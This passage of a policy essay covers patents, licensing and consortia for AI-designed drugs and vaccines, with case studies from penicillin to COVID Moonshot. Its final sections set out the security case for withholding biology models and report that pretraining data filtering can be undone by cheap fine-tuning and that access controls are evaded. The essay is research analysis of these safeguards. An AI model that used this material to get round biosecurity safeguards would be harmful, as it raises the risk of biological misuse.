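Google DeepMind's limits on how people may use the outputs of AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome resemble the reach-through claims that DuPont gave up. Such claims were also common for other materials, appearing in 29% of signed material transfer agreements in the 2005 survey.

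Restrictions on outputs can accumulate when a project uses several models. Suppose a university lab uses AlphaGenome to pick a genetic variant, AlphaFold 3 to model the resulting protein, and an open model to design a molecule that binds to it. A company that wants to develop the molecule can freely use the open model's output but not the outputs of the other two. It would have to repeat those two steps with other models, or get special permission, before it knew whether the design was any good. The lab would also have to record carefully which results depended on which model. A non-commercial licence can block a company more completely than a high fee, because it includes no price for commercial use.

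However, a model is easier to replace than a gene. Nobody can invent a substitute for the human gene that causes a disease, but companies that are not allowed to use AlphaFold 3 can now use OpenFold3 or OpenDDE instead. A restrictive model licence is therefore usually a temporary obstacle. It matters most when one closed model is much better than the alternatives, as IsoDDE seems to be on unfamiliar drug molecules.

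Companies usually protect private training data as trade secrets, meaning valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Unlike a patent, which lasts about twenty years and requires the inventor to publish the invention, a trade secret can last indefinitely without publication. But it gives the owner no rights against someone who discovers the same thing independently. OpenBind, for example, doesn't need permission to determine a protein structure that a drug company already has in its files.

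Drug companies' private structures are underused, but they are not really an anticommons, because no single company holds structures that all the others need. The AISB Network, for example, trained its model with data from only five of its nine members.

Weaker patents could make secrecy more common. Celera tried to patent its genes, mostly failed, and then hired a lawyer to design the contracts that Williams studied. Sampat and Williams warn that other firms might do the same if they can't get patents. This is one reason it matters whether companies can patent what AI helps them invent.

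### Who invented an AI-assisted invention

On 28 November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI with the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). Under the new guidance, only humans can be inventors, as a federal appeals court had already ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), and examiners should reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. The USPTO now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they generate ideas.

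The main change is in how examiners judge the human's role. The 2024 guidance used the courts' test for who counts as a joint inventor, which requires, among other things, a significant contribution to the invention. The USPTO now uses this test only to compare humans with each other. A person who worked alone with an AI system must meet the ordinary standard of conception, which means having "a specific, settled idea" of the solution, not just a general goal or research plan.

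The law firm Jones Day, in *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025), describes the revised guidance as pro-patent and pro-AI, and notes that it carries out a Trump administration executive order. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a significant policy shift that bases inventorship solely on human conception.

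The new standard may be harder to meet than this suggests. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model returns one that works. She had only a goal before she read the answer, and the guidance doesn't address whether reading and understanding it counts as conceiving the molecule. Under the guidance for plant patents, an inventor must have helped to create the plant as well as recognising that it was unique. If courts reason similarly about molecules, picking a good one from a model's list won't be enough. A chemist who specified most of the structure herself, or substantially changed the model's suggestion, would have a better case.

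Most applicants won't face this question at first, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. It is more likely to come up years later, when a competitor challenges a valuable patent in court, and the courts don't have to follow the guidance. Scientists who want strong patents should therefore keep records of what they asked a model and what they changed. Companies that file abroad first can't claim that earlier date at the USPTO if the foreign application names an AI system as its only inventor.

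The rule that only humans can be inventors reduces fragmentation in one way. A model's developer doesn't become a co-inventor just because its model supplied an idea, so a developer that wants a share of users' patents has to get it by contract. In a consortium, scientists from several companies may still be joint inventors. By default, US law lets each co-owner of a patent use the invention without asking the others, so joint ownership doesn't by itself create an anticommons. But all the co-owners normally have to join a lawsuit against an infringer, so any one of them may be able to block the suit by refusing to join.

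### Machine-generated prior art

An invention must also be new. Patent examiners compare it with the prior art, which is roughly everything that was public before the applicant filed. In the United States, inventors have a year to file after publishing their own work, but most other countries are stricter.

AI models can generate large amounts of possible prior art. Someone could ask a model for a million drug-like molecules and put the list online. Under US law, a publication that identifies a particular compound and enables a skilled chemist to make it can prevent anyone from later patenting that compound, even if the publication doesn't say what the compound is for. A researcher who later finds that the compound treats a disease may still be able to patent the treatment, but drug companies generally prefer a patent on the compound itself, which covers every use.

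The rule that inventors must be human determines who can get a patent. It leaves open whether machine-generated text counts as prior art, which can prevent a patent from being granted, and the 2025 guidance does not discuss prior art. In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public whether it should treat AI-generated disclosures differently from human ones, and whether examiners should presume that the AI-generated ones describe something that works.

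A bare list of molecules may block fewer later patents than it appears to, since an applicant can argue that chemists would not have known how to make the molecule being claimed. Predicted protein structures probably block even fewer of the patents drug companies want. Biohub's atlas, for example, shows protein shapes but not the drugs that might bind to them. A published design with a practical method for making it would be a much stronger obstacle to a patent.

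Open models could also make patents harder to get by making more inventions obvious. An invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If any chemist could get the same molecule by using an open model, a competitor could argue that the molecule was obvious. It is unclear how far courts will accept this argument.

Publishing designs can keep them free for everyone, which is attractive for research tools that many people need. Publishing is riskier for drug candidates. If nobody can patent a promising compound, companies may be unwilling to pay for clinical trials, and the compound may go unused.

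### What open release and consortia can clear

Supporters of open release sometimes say it solves the problem of fragmented ownership, and supporters of consortia say the same about pooling. The table compares the obstacles each approach can remove.

| Obstacle | Open release by the developer | Closed consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on using the model | Removed for everyone, if the licence is permissive | Removed for members |
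| The developer's patents on the model | Removed if the licence covers them | Removed for members, if their contract covers them |
| Secret training data | Removed only if the developer publishes the data too | Members benefit through the model but usually can't see each other's data |
| An outsider's patent on a drug target or compound | Remains | Remains |
| Later patents on the same design | Often blocked, if the developer publishes the design | Not blocked while the design is secret |

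Developers can license only the rights they have. Apache 2.0, which OpenFold uses, licenses contributors' patents that cover their contributions, but gives users no rights under anyone else's patent on a drug target. The pricing model suggests that open release by one of many owners may mostly help the remaining owners, who can then charge more. Release helps most when the developer controls the main bottleneck, as DuPont did with its mice.

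A consortium has the same problem with outsiders' patents, and it may create a new one by excluding non-members. Some pools for medicines license everyone on common terms, but a consortium may keep its inputs for its members. Suppose the five owners in the pricing model let only members use their inputs, free of charge, and members have a third of all potential projects. Then a third of all projects go ahead, which is twice as many as under five separate owners but fewer than the half that a pool open to everyone would allow. Outsiders could afford to carry out a sixth of their projects under separate ownership, but now they can carry out none.

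Consortia can also reduce competition. If two companies have equally good models, users can choose the cheaper one, and the price should fall close to the cost of running them. If the companies sell access to both models jointly, they can charge the monopoly price, so competition authorities are generally more comfortable with pools of patents that users need together than with pools of rival technologies. Most structure-prediction models are rivals in this sense, so the usual economic argument for patent pools doesn't justify pooling them. A better argument for the AISB Network is that its members' data produce a more accurate model together than separately.

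Some open consortia deal with ownership before the research starts. The Structural Genomics Consortium, which leads LIGAND-AI with Pfizer, publishes its research results and does not patent them. Companies that fund it therefore can't block each other with patents on those results, but they can still patent drugs they develop from them.

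## Getting from a published design to a manufactured product

Even with permission to use a design, somebody still has to run clinical trials and build or hire a factory, and both usually cost far more than the design did. COVID Moonshot, an open project that designed antiviral drugs, is a fairly cheap example. Boby, Fearon and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* that a $10 million grant was paying to improve the project's compounds and test them in the laboratory and in animals. They expected to need another $7.5 million, plus the cost of developing a production process, before they could test whether a drug worked in patients. The largest trials come after that. In January 2025, according to BioWorld, the US government awarded the Japanese company Shionogi $375 million, about 22 times what OpenFold3's computing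 cost, to develop a single drug for preventing COVID-19.

Manufacturing also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and which papers and patents leave out. A paper may list the ingredients and temperatures without explaining which impurities matter or how to tell that a batch is about to fail. Inventors have to disclose how to make what they patent, but Griffen, Boulet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enabling equitable and affordable access to novel therapeutics for pandemic preparedness* that critics complain inventors rarely disclose the best method in full. A company that has never made a similar product has to hire people who have, or learn by making the same mistakes they did.

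### Why two willing firms may both wait

Suppose a university publishes a vaccine design that anyone may use. A drug developer would have to spend $100 million on trials, and a manufacturer would have to spend the same amount on a factory. In an epidemic, the manufacturer has to start building before the trial results are in. If both firms invest, each earns $150 million. A firm that invests alone loses its $100 million. The table shows the profits in millions of dollars, with the developer's first.

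| | Manufacturer builds | Manufacturer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs trials | 50, 50 | −100, 0 |
| Developer waits | 0, −100 | 0, 0 |

Both firms will invest if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to wait, both will wait, even though they would be better off if both invested. A developer that thinks the manufacturer will invest with probability p has an expected profit of 150p − 100 from running the trials. This is positive only if p is above 2/3, so a developer that puts the chance at 60% will wait.

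A binding contract between the two firms or a guarantee from a third party solves this problem. If a government promises to refund half the loss of a firm whose partner backs out, each firm needs only a 50% chance that the other will invest. A full refund removes the risk of going first. If the promise works, both firms invest and the government pays nothing. A large advance order that raises each firm's revenue to $200 million also lowers the required chance to 50%, but the buyer has to pay for the vaccine.

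Now suppose that rivals can copy the vaccine cheaply once the trials show that it works, and competition cuts each firm's revenue to $90 million. Each firm then loses $10 million even if both invest, so a promise that the other will invest no longer helps. The problem is now free-riding, and the remedy is exclusive rights, a subsidy or a buyer willing to pay more. The example also leaves out the risk that the trials fail, which makes investors demand a much higher return.

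A consortium can deal with both problems. Its members can agree who runs the trials and who builds the factory, and their engineers can teach each other things that nobody has written down. A government that joins can promise to buy the product. Exclusive access to the results gives members a head start over imitators. Unlike the AISB Network, which pools data to improve a model, such a consortium has to share the work of production.

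### Penicillin

Penicillin shows that a published discovery may be of little use without a manufacturing process. Alexander Fleming discovered its effect on bacteria in 1928 and published it the next year, but until the early 1940s chemists could not make enough for even a clinical trial. Doctors extracted the drug from treated patients' urine and reused it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*.

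In 1941 the British scientists Howard Florey and Norman Heatley went to the United States for help producing penicillin, and a government agricultural laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, took on the job. Much of the necessary know-how came from the food industry. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* recounts that American companies already grew moulds in large vats to make acids for food and drink, and that Pfizer had made citric acid this way since 1919.

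Two federal agencies then organised a joint effort by universities, foundations and more than twenty drug companies, which shared technical information more freely than usual, according to *Alexander Fleming*. US penicillin output rose roughly 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to about 6.8 trillion in 1945. The government did research in its own laboratory, made companies license their penicillin patents to it, and gave them a sure customer in the armed forces, which wanted a large supply before D-Day.

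The programme was secret, so companies outside it got little of this know-how. In occupied France, the Institut Pasteur and the company Rhône-Poulenc had access to Fleming's mould but made only enough penicillin for about 30 patients before the war ended, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Shortages would have held them back anyway, so their low output can't show how much the secrecy mattered.

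The wartime production of penicillin is strong evidence that public money and shared manufacturing knowledge can turn a known substance into a mass product within a few years. It is weaker evidence that private consortia could do the same, because companies in peacetime can refuse to license their patents and seldom have the military as a customer.

### SEMATECH

SEMATECH is a better test of a peacetime consortium. Fourteen US chip companies founded it in 1987, when Japanese competitors were gaining ground and the Defense Department considered this a security problem. The department paid half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget, according to the National Academies, and the government eventually contributed about $850 million.

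SEMATECH improved the equipment and methods that all its members used, and helped the industry test tools together and set standards. It did not design or sell chips. Each member contributed staff and 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. In return, members could buy SEMATECH-funded equipment six to nine months before anyone else, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*. The results were closed at first and then open, like an AI model that a consortium releases after a period of exclusive use.

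Irwin and Klenow, in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, tested two explanations of what SEMATECH achieved. Members should have spent more on research if it got them to do work they would otherwise have avoided because competitors could copy it, and less if it mainly stopped them from repeating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow estimate that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, three times the federal subsidy. They conclude that SEMATECH reduced duplication and that this does not justify a subsidy, presumably because companies that save money by sharing can pay for it themselves.

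*SEMATECH Revisited* describes the estimated effect as small and only marginally significant, and finds several problems with the study's methods. The conclusion about subsidies doesn't quite follow either. In the two-firm example, both firms would gain from investing but may still wait, so public money could help them start. Later chip consortia in the United States and Japan ran entirely on their members' money, which could mean that the first subsidy had worked or that companies never needed one.

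American chipmakers recovered, but Reason credits a weaker dollar, trade deals with Japan and a market in which memory chips mattered less more than it credits SEMATECH. There is therefore better evidence that SEMATECH saved its members some duplicated research than that it increased the country's output of chips.

### COVID Moonshot

If anyone may make a product, several companies can compete on price, and supply doesn't end when one of them goes bankrupt or loses interest. Countries without their own producers have the most to gain. Some got no COVID-19 vaccines until two years after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, according to *An mRNA technology transfer programme and economic sustainability in health care*.

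COVID Moonshot tried to design a drug that any company could make. In March 2020, scientists at Diamond Light Source found 78 chemical fragments that stick to a protein the coronavirus needs to reproduce. They posted the results online, and the project asked chemists everywhere to combine the fragments into larger molecules. It received more than 18,000 designs, made more than 2,400 compounds and published its results without patenting them.

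Machine learning helped mainly with planning how to make each molecule and estimating how difficult that would be. Physics simulations, run on volunteers' computers, estimated how tightly each molecule would bind, and experienced chemists chose which to make. In a 2025 announcement, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit drug developer that later led the project, somewhat overstated the software's role by calling one resulting compound the first coronavirus antiviral "with its origins in artificial intelligence".

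The charity Wellcome provided £8 million in September 2021, on behalf of a fund for COVID-19 treatments, and DNDi expected the first clinical trials in 2022. That year the team chose a lead compound, DNDI-6510, but it made animals' bodies break it down faster. The researchers dropped it because they could not keep its level in the blood high enough for full safety tests, as Griffen, Fearon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open-science discovery of DNDI-6510, a compound that addresses genotoxic and metabolic liabilities*.

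A related consortium called ASAP, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, developed a backup compound, ASAP-0017445. DNDi nominated it for preclinical development in September 2025, with Wellcome supporting the early work. By March 2026, six years after Moonshot began, the backup had passed a first phase of toxicology testing, but nobody had tested any of Moonshot's compounds in people. DNDi still had to arrange pharmaceutical-grade production and formal safety studies, and was looking for partners to help run the trials and manufacture the drug.

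DNDI-6510 had a biological problem that a patent would not have fixed, and about 90% of preclinical drug candidates never reach clinical studies, according to DNDi's *How are life-saving drugs discovered?*, so this doesn't prove that openness failed. But some of the scientists involved think the lack of a patent slowed them down. Griffen and colleagues describe free-riding worries like those in the two-firm example. They report that some manufacturers held back because rivals might develop their own production methods at the same time, and that several charities refused to pay for research without a patent to control later licensing. The team had to keep the structure of its chosen drug secret for a while to reassure possible partners.

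DNDi's 2025 annual report goes further, claiming that no manufacturer or funder wanted to invest because nobody owned the compounds. This is an exaggeration, since Wellcome funded the work without a patent and several manufacturers expressed interest in joining if early trials in patients went well.

Moonshot's clearest success so far is ensitrelvir, another antiviral, which belongs to Shionogi. The company used some of the project's published crystal structures when developing it. Japan authorised the drug in November 2022, according to Fierce Pharma's *Shionogi's COVID antiviral Xocova passes muster with FDA as post-exposure preventative*. In June 2026 the United States approved it for people exposed to the virus, after a trial in which it cut their risk of symptomatic COVID-19 by 67%, according to Consultant360. Open data helped here because Shionogi had its own compound and enough money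 for trials.

Projects with open designs can also have a single point of failure. Moonshot relied on Enamine, a Ukrainian company, to make its compounds, and DNDi's list of press coverage includes a Bloomberg report that the war had hobbled the work. Although the designs were public, moving the chemistry elsewhere would have taken time.

### SKYCovione

SKYCovione is a computationally designed vaccine that reached the market. Scientists at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design designed two proteins that assemble into a tiny particle carrying 60 copies of the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells. According to Precision Vaccinations' *SKYCovione™ COVID-19 Vaccine*, the South Korean company SK bioscience made the vaccine, GSK supplied an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations provided some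 of the funding. The university licensed its technology royalty-free for the duration of the pandemic.

*Advances in virus-like particle-based SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that SKYCovione produced a stronger antibody response than AstraZeneca's vaccine in a trial with 4,036 participants in six countries. South Korea approved SKYCovione in mid-2022 and had agreed to buy 10 million doses, but only about 3,700 people had received it by November. SK bioscience had delivered a first batch of about 600,000 doses, then stopped production and said it would resume if the government asked (Kim, 2022, *SK Bio "hasn't manufactured SKYCovione after first batch"*).

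In The Asia Business Daily's *No Additional Orders for Korea's First Domestic Vaccine*, the company blamed low demand and its late entry into the market. People had already had their first two doses of other vaccines. Exports might have helped, but Lee (2022), in *SK bioscience temporarily halts production of COVID-19 vaccine due to falling demand*, reports that stricter approval requirements had delayed them. The WHO did not list the vaccine for emergency use until June 2023 (Vecchione, 2023), about a year after Korea approved it.

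The parties solved the coordination problem in this case. The university charged no royalties, a company built up production, outside funders shared the cost and a government ordered doses in advance. The vaccine still came about 18 months after the first COVID-19 vaccines, and more manufacturers would only have competed for the same few customers. The advance order also helped less than it might have, because the company made only about 6% of the ordered doses before stopping production.

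### A licence without the know-how

The Medicines Patent Pool, an organisation in Geneva, negotiates licences with patent holders and passes them on to companies that supply poorer countries. *Intellectual property licensing of therapeutics during the COVID-19 crisis* explains that a licence gives a company legal permission to make and sell a patented product on set terms. For a pill, that permission may be nearly all a company needs. Pfizer licensed its COVID-19 drug nirmatrelvir to the pool in November 2021, and 13 months later the WHO approved a generic version from the Indian company Hetero. Generic manufacturers are used to working out how to make a known small molecule, and they can show that their pill delivers the same compound in the same amounts.

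Vaccines are harder to manufacture from a published design. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines use tiny fat particles to give cells instructions for making a viral protein. Small changes in how a factory makes the particles can alter the product, so a new manufacturer may have to run its own trials.

*'Our project, your problem?'* (Herder, Benavides and Habibi, 2024) describes a programme that the WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool launched in June 2021 to spread this technology, with a South African consortium at its centre. Moderna had already promised not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, which was much like giving everyone a free licence, but it did not share its know-how with the programme. Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, therefore developed its own version from published information and made its first laboratory batches in early 2022. This was quick, but Moderna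 had by then been selling its vaccine for more than a year, and Afrigen still had much to do before it would have an approved product.

The programme was set up to share a process as well as permission to use it. Afrigen develops the method and trains other manufacturers, the South African company Biovac was chosen to produce at larger scale, and the Medicines Patent Pool handles fundraising and legal work, according to *Ensuring vaccine access through local production*. *Advancing Vaccinology Capacity* reports that the programme had provided training and transferred the technology to 15 countries by 2024. That is progress, though training a country's scientists doesn't mean it can make an approved vaccine. *Decolonizing global health governance through knowledge* says that the WHO and the pool kept most of the authority, which left their partners with little influence over priorities and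 sales.

The programme shows that manufacturers can share know-how without forming a closed consortium. But somebody has to pay for the teaching, which goes much faster if people who already know the process take part.

### Coordinating without closing the science

Governments and funders can solve many of these problems without keeping the underlying research secret.

| Tool | What it does | Main weakness |
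|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive licence | Lets several companies make the product | Doesn't pay for trials or teach the process |
| Advance purchase commitment | Assures manufacturers of a buyer | The buyer may no longer need the product when it arrives |
| Regulatory exclusivity | Protects the company that pays for trials | Keeps prices higher while it lasts |
| Public manufacturing | Provides a factory when no company will build one | Taxpayers bear the cost, including when the factory is idle |

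The hepatitis C drug ravidasvir was licensed non-exclusively, with extra promises attached. DNDi obtained rights from the company that discovered it, and the Egyptian manufacturer Pharco agreed to keep the price affordable and share its production process. Malaysia approved a treatment containing ravidasvir in 2021 at $300 to $500 per course, when earlier treatments had cost nearly $100,000 in some countries, according to DNDi. Pharco's promise on price probably mattered more than competition between manufacturers. Even with these terms, Thailand did not register the treatment until early 2026, although its health ministry had co-sponsored the trial.

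The ASAP consortium changed its approach after Moonshot's difficulties. It now patents only the exact molecules it plans to test in people, so other scientists can develop similar ones. It publishes its failed compounds quickly but holds back data on its best compounds until the patent application is public. By default, any company can get a licence. If no partner will accept those terms, the members can vote to grant exclusive rights in rich countries only, and the partner must then reserve half its production for poorer countries at cost. This approach makes ASAP less open for a while, but it gives the consortium something to bargain with.

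Regulatory exclusivity could protect a manufacturer even if nobody held a patent. In the United States, a company that wins approval for a new small-molecule drug generally gets five years in which generic manufacturers can't rely on its trial data. The period starts at approval, which suits pandemic drugs because their patents might expire before an outbreak occurs. But five years of protection is worth little if the outbreak ends within a year, so a pandemic drug would probably need an advance purchase commitment too.

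A purchase commitment works best when the buyer knows it will want the product. Donors have used one for pneumococcal vaccines, which new infants need every year. For an unpredictable pandemic, paying a manufacturer to keep a factory and trained staff ready may work better. A public factory could also fill this role, and the Peoria laboratory shows that a government can also develop a manufacturing process well.

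### The model, the design and the process

A developer can release a model, the designs made with it, and the manufacturing process separately. The cases here differ mainly in how open the designs and the manufacturing process are.

| Case | Design or discovery | Process know-how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Published in 1929 | Shared within a secret wartime programme | Mass production by 1945 |
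| SEMATECH | Each company kept its own chips | Shared, with early access for members | Less duplicated research, perhaps |
| Moonshot and ASAP | Published, later with narrow patents | Still under development | No human trials by March 2026 |
| SKYCovione | Licensed royalty-free | Held by SK bioscience | Approved, but hardly used |
| mRNA programme | Published, with Moderna's patents unenforced | Rebuilt by Afrigen and taught to partners | Training in 15 countries by 2024 |

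The argument for consortia applies mostly to the manufacturing process, where companies have to invest together and know-how is hardest to write down. Even there, members may need only a short head start, as in SEMATECH. The argument from competition and low prices applies to both the design and the process, because a free design doesn't lead to many manufacturers if only one company knows how to make the product. Arguments about replication concern the model, and publishing it doesn't reveal to competitors how a factory works.

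In the late 1990s and early 2000s, drug companies began to share early-stage data and tools in what they called "pre-competitive" collaborations (DNDi, 2025), while still competing over their own drugs.

The high cost of trials and factories is a poor reason to keep a model closed, because investors in a factory mainly need protection for the product it will make. A company can publish its model and still patent a drug designed with it, unless open models eventually make such drugs too obvious to patent. The company may have other commercial reasons to withhold the model, such as recovering the cost of training it or staying ahead in drug discovery.

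## The security case for withholding a model

Developers also withhold models because someone could use them to cause harm. In biology, the main fear is that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. The argument for withholding the weights has five premises:

1. The model would make people who want to cause harm more capable.
2. They could not get the same help elsewhere.
3. The developer cannot undo a release.
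4. Withholding the model delays the arrival of an open equivalent.
5. The benefits lost during the delay are smaller than the harm avoided.

The first two premises together mean that the release has a marginal risk, which is the risk of harm beyond what is already possible without it. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, propose marginal risk as the main test for foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. They compare an open model with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. If anyone can find a piece of information in a library, a model that repeats it adds little risk.

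### Added capability

Evidence that AI can help with dangerous biology has grown quickly. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

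None of this shows how much difference a model makes. The Stanford team already had expertise and a laboratory, and the survey only records opinions. Anthropic said its cases were not evidence of an imminent threat and that it is hard to tell whether a user means harm.

The best objection to the first premise is that someone with a design for a pathogen would still have to make it, which takes expertise, equipment and laboratory experience. Bommasani and colleagues made this point, and also argued that the worrying information in language models was already on Wikipedia. Their second argument is weaker now. In 2025 OpenAI tested models on tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting rather than on encyclopedia facts. The best models scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management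 of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026). However, answering questions about laboratory work is still much easier than doing it.

Specialised models vary a lot in how much they could help an attacker. A model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins would probably help less than one that predicts how easily a virus spreads. Developers therefore have to assess each model, but few report doing so. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the 1,196 biology models in its database. Of the models with assessments, 60% are among the most advanced language models, and only about a dozen are specialised.

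### Availability elsewhere

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time on the tacit knowledge test. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, so on this evidence the release gave a would-be attacker little that was not already available.

The risk added by releasing a model openly depends more on how it compares with other open models than with closed ones. A closed model may be equally capable but refuse dangerous requests, and its developer can ban users. An open model that only matches a closed one in capability could therefore still add a lot of risk.

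Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the amount of testing a release needs should depend on its marginal risk. They work at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They recommend the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for an open model that would exceed the best closed ones. A model that only matched them would get standard tests, and one well below them would need only light checks. They also recommend testing what a skilled, well-funded user could make the model do by modifying it, because the developer's safeguards may not remain in place after release.

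The main weakness of the marginal-risk test is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds 5% to the existing risk. Each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together they have raised the risk by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, warns about this kind of compounding. One remedy is to also compare each new model with what was available on a fixed earlier date. This would show the total increase, although it wouldn't settle which developer should have stopped.

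### Irreversibility

A developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back weights it has already released. Hosting sites can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes removal as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find another copy.

Release can't be undone, which is a good reason to wait if the developer expects to learn something important in the meantime, such as whether the model helps with a dangerous task. It doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because delay also causes irreversible harm. If a model would have led to a drug a year earlier, the patients who died during that year can't benefit from a later release.

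Withholding a model is also less secure than it sounds, and keeping the weights private probably does more to stop amateurs than governments. The weights could be stolen, and the report warns that data centres may be unable to stop the most sophisticated attackers, although it identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Access controls on hosted models can also fail. Anthropic said that significant dual-use research efforts were associated with "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls".

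### Filtering the training data

Some developers try to avoid choosing between releasing and withholding a model by filtering its pretraining data. They remove dangerous material before the main training run to keep the model from learning it. A safeguard added after training, such as teaching a language model to refuse certain requests, leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place.

Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of ESM3 made it much worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins, with little loss on others. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a DNA model, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

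Filtering offers much less protection if users can teach the model what was filtered out with little further training. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested this with BioRiskEval, a set of tests of a model's abilities with viruses. They found that further training quickly restored some of Evo 2's missing abilities. The gains carried over well to closely related viruses but much less well to more distant ones. The filtered model also contained some useful information before any further training, perhaps because viruses share general features with the organisms in its training data.

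Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they could not tell exactly how much the filtering had removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues solved this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) by training filtered and unfiltered models from scratch. They used the design of the protein language model ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the loosest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

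| Task | Effect on viral proteins | Effect on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden parts of a sequence | Worse at every size | Almost none |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | Clearly worse in the two largest models | Almost none |
| Predicting which distant parts of a protein touch | Worse from 150 million weights upwards | Slightly better at some sizes |

Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and there was almost none in some others.

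Maiwald and colleagues could restore nearly all of the performance that models had lost because data was left out of their training. They did this by training the models on the missing data. The computing cost rose with model size but was at most about $80, even for the largest model. That figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, though for proteins most of the data is public. Training the models this way would also take some skill in machine learning.

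Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested a single model design, which is weaker on viral proteins than some others. They measured how well the models predict properties of viruses, but nobody knows how to convert those scores into a risk of harm. They also kept their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code private for security reasons, so replicating the result requires training new models.

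Filtering that costs $80 to reverse won't stop a competent attacker or a competent vaccine researcher who needs the missing ability, so it may do little harm as well as little good. It probably works best as a small extra barrier against people with few skills, although they may not be able to do much with a protein model anyway. The cost of reversing it could become a more serious obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also found that their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to perform well on that family, which suggests that filtering would work better if the missing data were hard to get.

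Few biology models have even this much protection. Epoch AI found documented safeguards of any kind for 3.2% of the models in its database. The share was 95% among the most advanced language models and 1.4% among the rest. These percentages work out to only about 17 specialised models with safeguards, about six of which filtered their training data.

Many of these models may be too harmless to need safeguards, so the low figure is less alarming than it looks. The share of dangerous models with safeguards would be more informative, but too few models have had risk assessments for anyone to calculate it. Epoch AI also did not test whether the safeguards work.

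### What secrecy cost in wartime

The fourth and fifth premises are about what happens while a technology is secret. The best historical evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 inventions secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the effects of these orders. They covered roughly one in 25 patent applications, including some for radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. In the most affected fields, they covered more than half of new applications at the height of the war. An inventor who broke an order could go to prison for two years. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of 1945.

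The secrecy orders seem to have worked. Gross tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "penicillin". Their use in other patents and in books jumped only after the orders ended. This shows that the secrets mostly stayed out of print, but enemy governments may still have learned them in other ways.

Secrecy also had costs:

- **Delay.** Inventors who applied in 1940 or 1941 and received an order waited about two and a half years longer for a patent, which roughly doubled the usual wait.
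- **Lost products.** About 10% of new technical terms from ordinary chemical patents appeared in the catalogues of the chemical company DuPont. In 1944 and 1946, almost none of the terms from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949.
- **Less invention by the same firms.** Among firms without wartime research contracts, those whose patents in a field were all secret became about 40 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than those with hardly any secret patents. The gap was still about 26 points in 1956–60.
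- **Less invention by others.** Inventions from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while those from 1945 were secret for months at most. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after adjusting for differences between years.

The drop in citations came mainly from patents filed three or four years later, and the drop then faded. Gross therefore thinks that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but didn't make people forget the original ideas. The total damage may have been limited, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

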